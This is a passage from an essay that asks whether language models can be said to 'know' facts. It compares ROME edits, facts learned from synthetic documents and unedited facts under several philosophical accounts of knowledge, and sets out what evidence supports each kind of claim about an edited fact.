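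A ROME edit gives the model no evidence for the new answer. If an editor used ROME only to insert verified facts, one could perhaps call the process reliable, but the reliability would come from the editor. Training on documents gives the model something closer to testimony. But in *Negation Neglect*, models came to treat a story as true even when the documents included warnings that it was false, so they were not judging what the documents supported.

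This last problem matters most for a definition that requires knowledge to come from intellectual virtue, which for a model would mean aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, and found that this definition was the most popular. Of the philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. More thought that such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists.

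### Whether knowledge needs a stored item

Fierro and colleagues also consider a definition that treats knowledge as basic, not as a kind of belief. For language models, they translate this as having a fact in a "knowledge bank". Of their definitions, this is the closest to the knowledge neuron thesis. It was also the least popular among the philosophers, 84% of whom disagreed with it. But the philosophers may have been rejecting the idea that knowledge is basic, not the idea that it is stored.

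Some theories don't require a stored item. Herrmann and Levinstein describe traditions in decision theory and philosophy that infer people's beliefs from their choices, behaviour and speech. People successfully explained each other in terms of beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain. On this view, we can justifiably say that a model knows the capital of Canada if saying so helps us predict what the model will do across many questions and tasks. The fourth step of the argument would then matter much less, because a model could know facts even if no set of MLP weights contained them.

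In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein studied representations partly because they thought the behaviour of language models was too limited for this approach. Models cannot collect on a bet, for example, so researchers can't use betting to measure their confidence. Models that write and run software now provide more behaviour to interpret.

Others think the word "knows" does more harm than good. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's view that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things. Representing the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

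Niu and colleagues object to the word because of how the metaphor affects research, a concern that the reply to Shanahan does not answer. They want researchers to study patterns of token expression without "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning". Calling a change "knowledge editing" can lead readers to expect that the model will draw the right conclusions from it, even if the experimenters tested only a sentence and two paraphrases. But "token expression pattern" can also mislead, because it suggests a narrower change than training on documents often produces. Either term is less likely to mislead if researchers say which tests the model passed.

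### The accounts applied to three cases

The table compares an unedited common fact (Ottawa is the capital of Canada), a ROME edit (Rome is the capital), and a plausible falsehood a model learned from synthetic documents (bakers bake cakes at 450°F). Because the last two claims are false, every row except the one on justified true belief tests whether the model treats the claim as it would have to treat a true one to know it.

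| Account | Unedited common fact | ROME edit | Fact from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Stable across wordings | Probably | Partly, and the answer spreads to other questions | Mostly |
| Guides reasoning and action | Probably | Sometimes, mainly in questions that name the subject | Often, but less reliably in unfamiliar tasks |
| Justified true belief | Possibly, depending on what counts as a justification | No | No, because it is false |
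| Useful way of speaking | Yes | Only for the kinds of question tested | Often |

The entries for the unedited fact are partly assumptions, because the available tests of rewording mostly use harder questions. The ROME edit and the document-trained fact have the same result under the first and fourth accounts, and differ mainly under the second and third. An experiment that measures only right answers therefore won't distinguish the two methods, and neither will a dispute about justification.

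### What researchers can claim from each level of evidence

If an edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, researchers can claim to have changed its response to that prompt. If it also gives that answer to paraphrases and to prompts that use other names for the subject, they can claim that the edit attached the answer to the subject. To claim that the edit changed a particular relation, such as a country's capital, they also need to show that the model still answers other questions about the country as before and responds sensibly to negated statements.

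To claim that the model believes the new fact, we need evidence that it uses the fact. The model should infer consequences that its training did not state, apply the fact in tasks that do not mention it, and maintain it when someone objects without good evidence. The claim would be stronger if changing the model's internal representation of the fact changed those responses in the expected way.

To claim that the model holds the edited fact the same way it holds its other knowledge, researchers would have to run all these tests on similar, unedited facts in the same model and find similar failure rates. To count as knowledge, the edited fact must also be true and, on most accounts, the model must have a suitable basis for it.

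Even if a model passes all these tests, the results may not show which of its weights store the fact, so a claim that MLP layers store it needs separate evidence.
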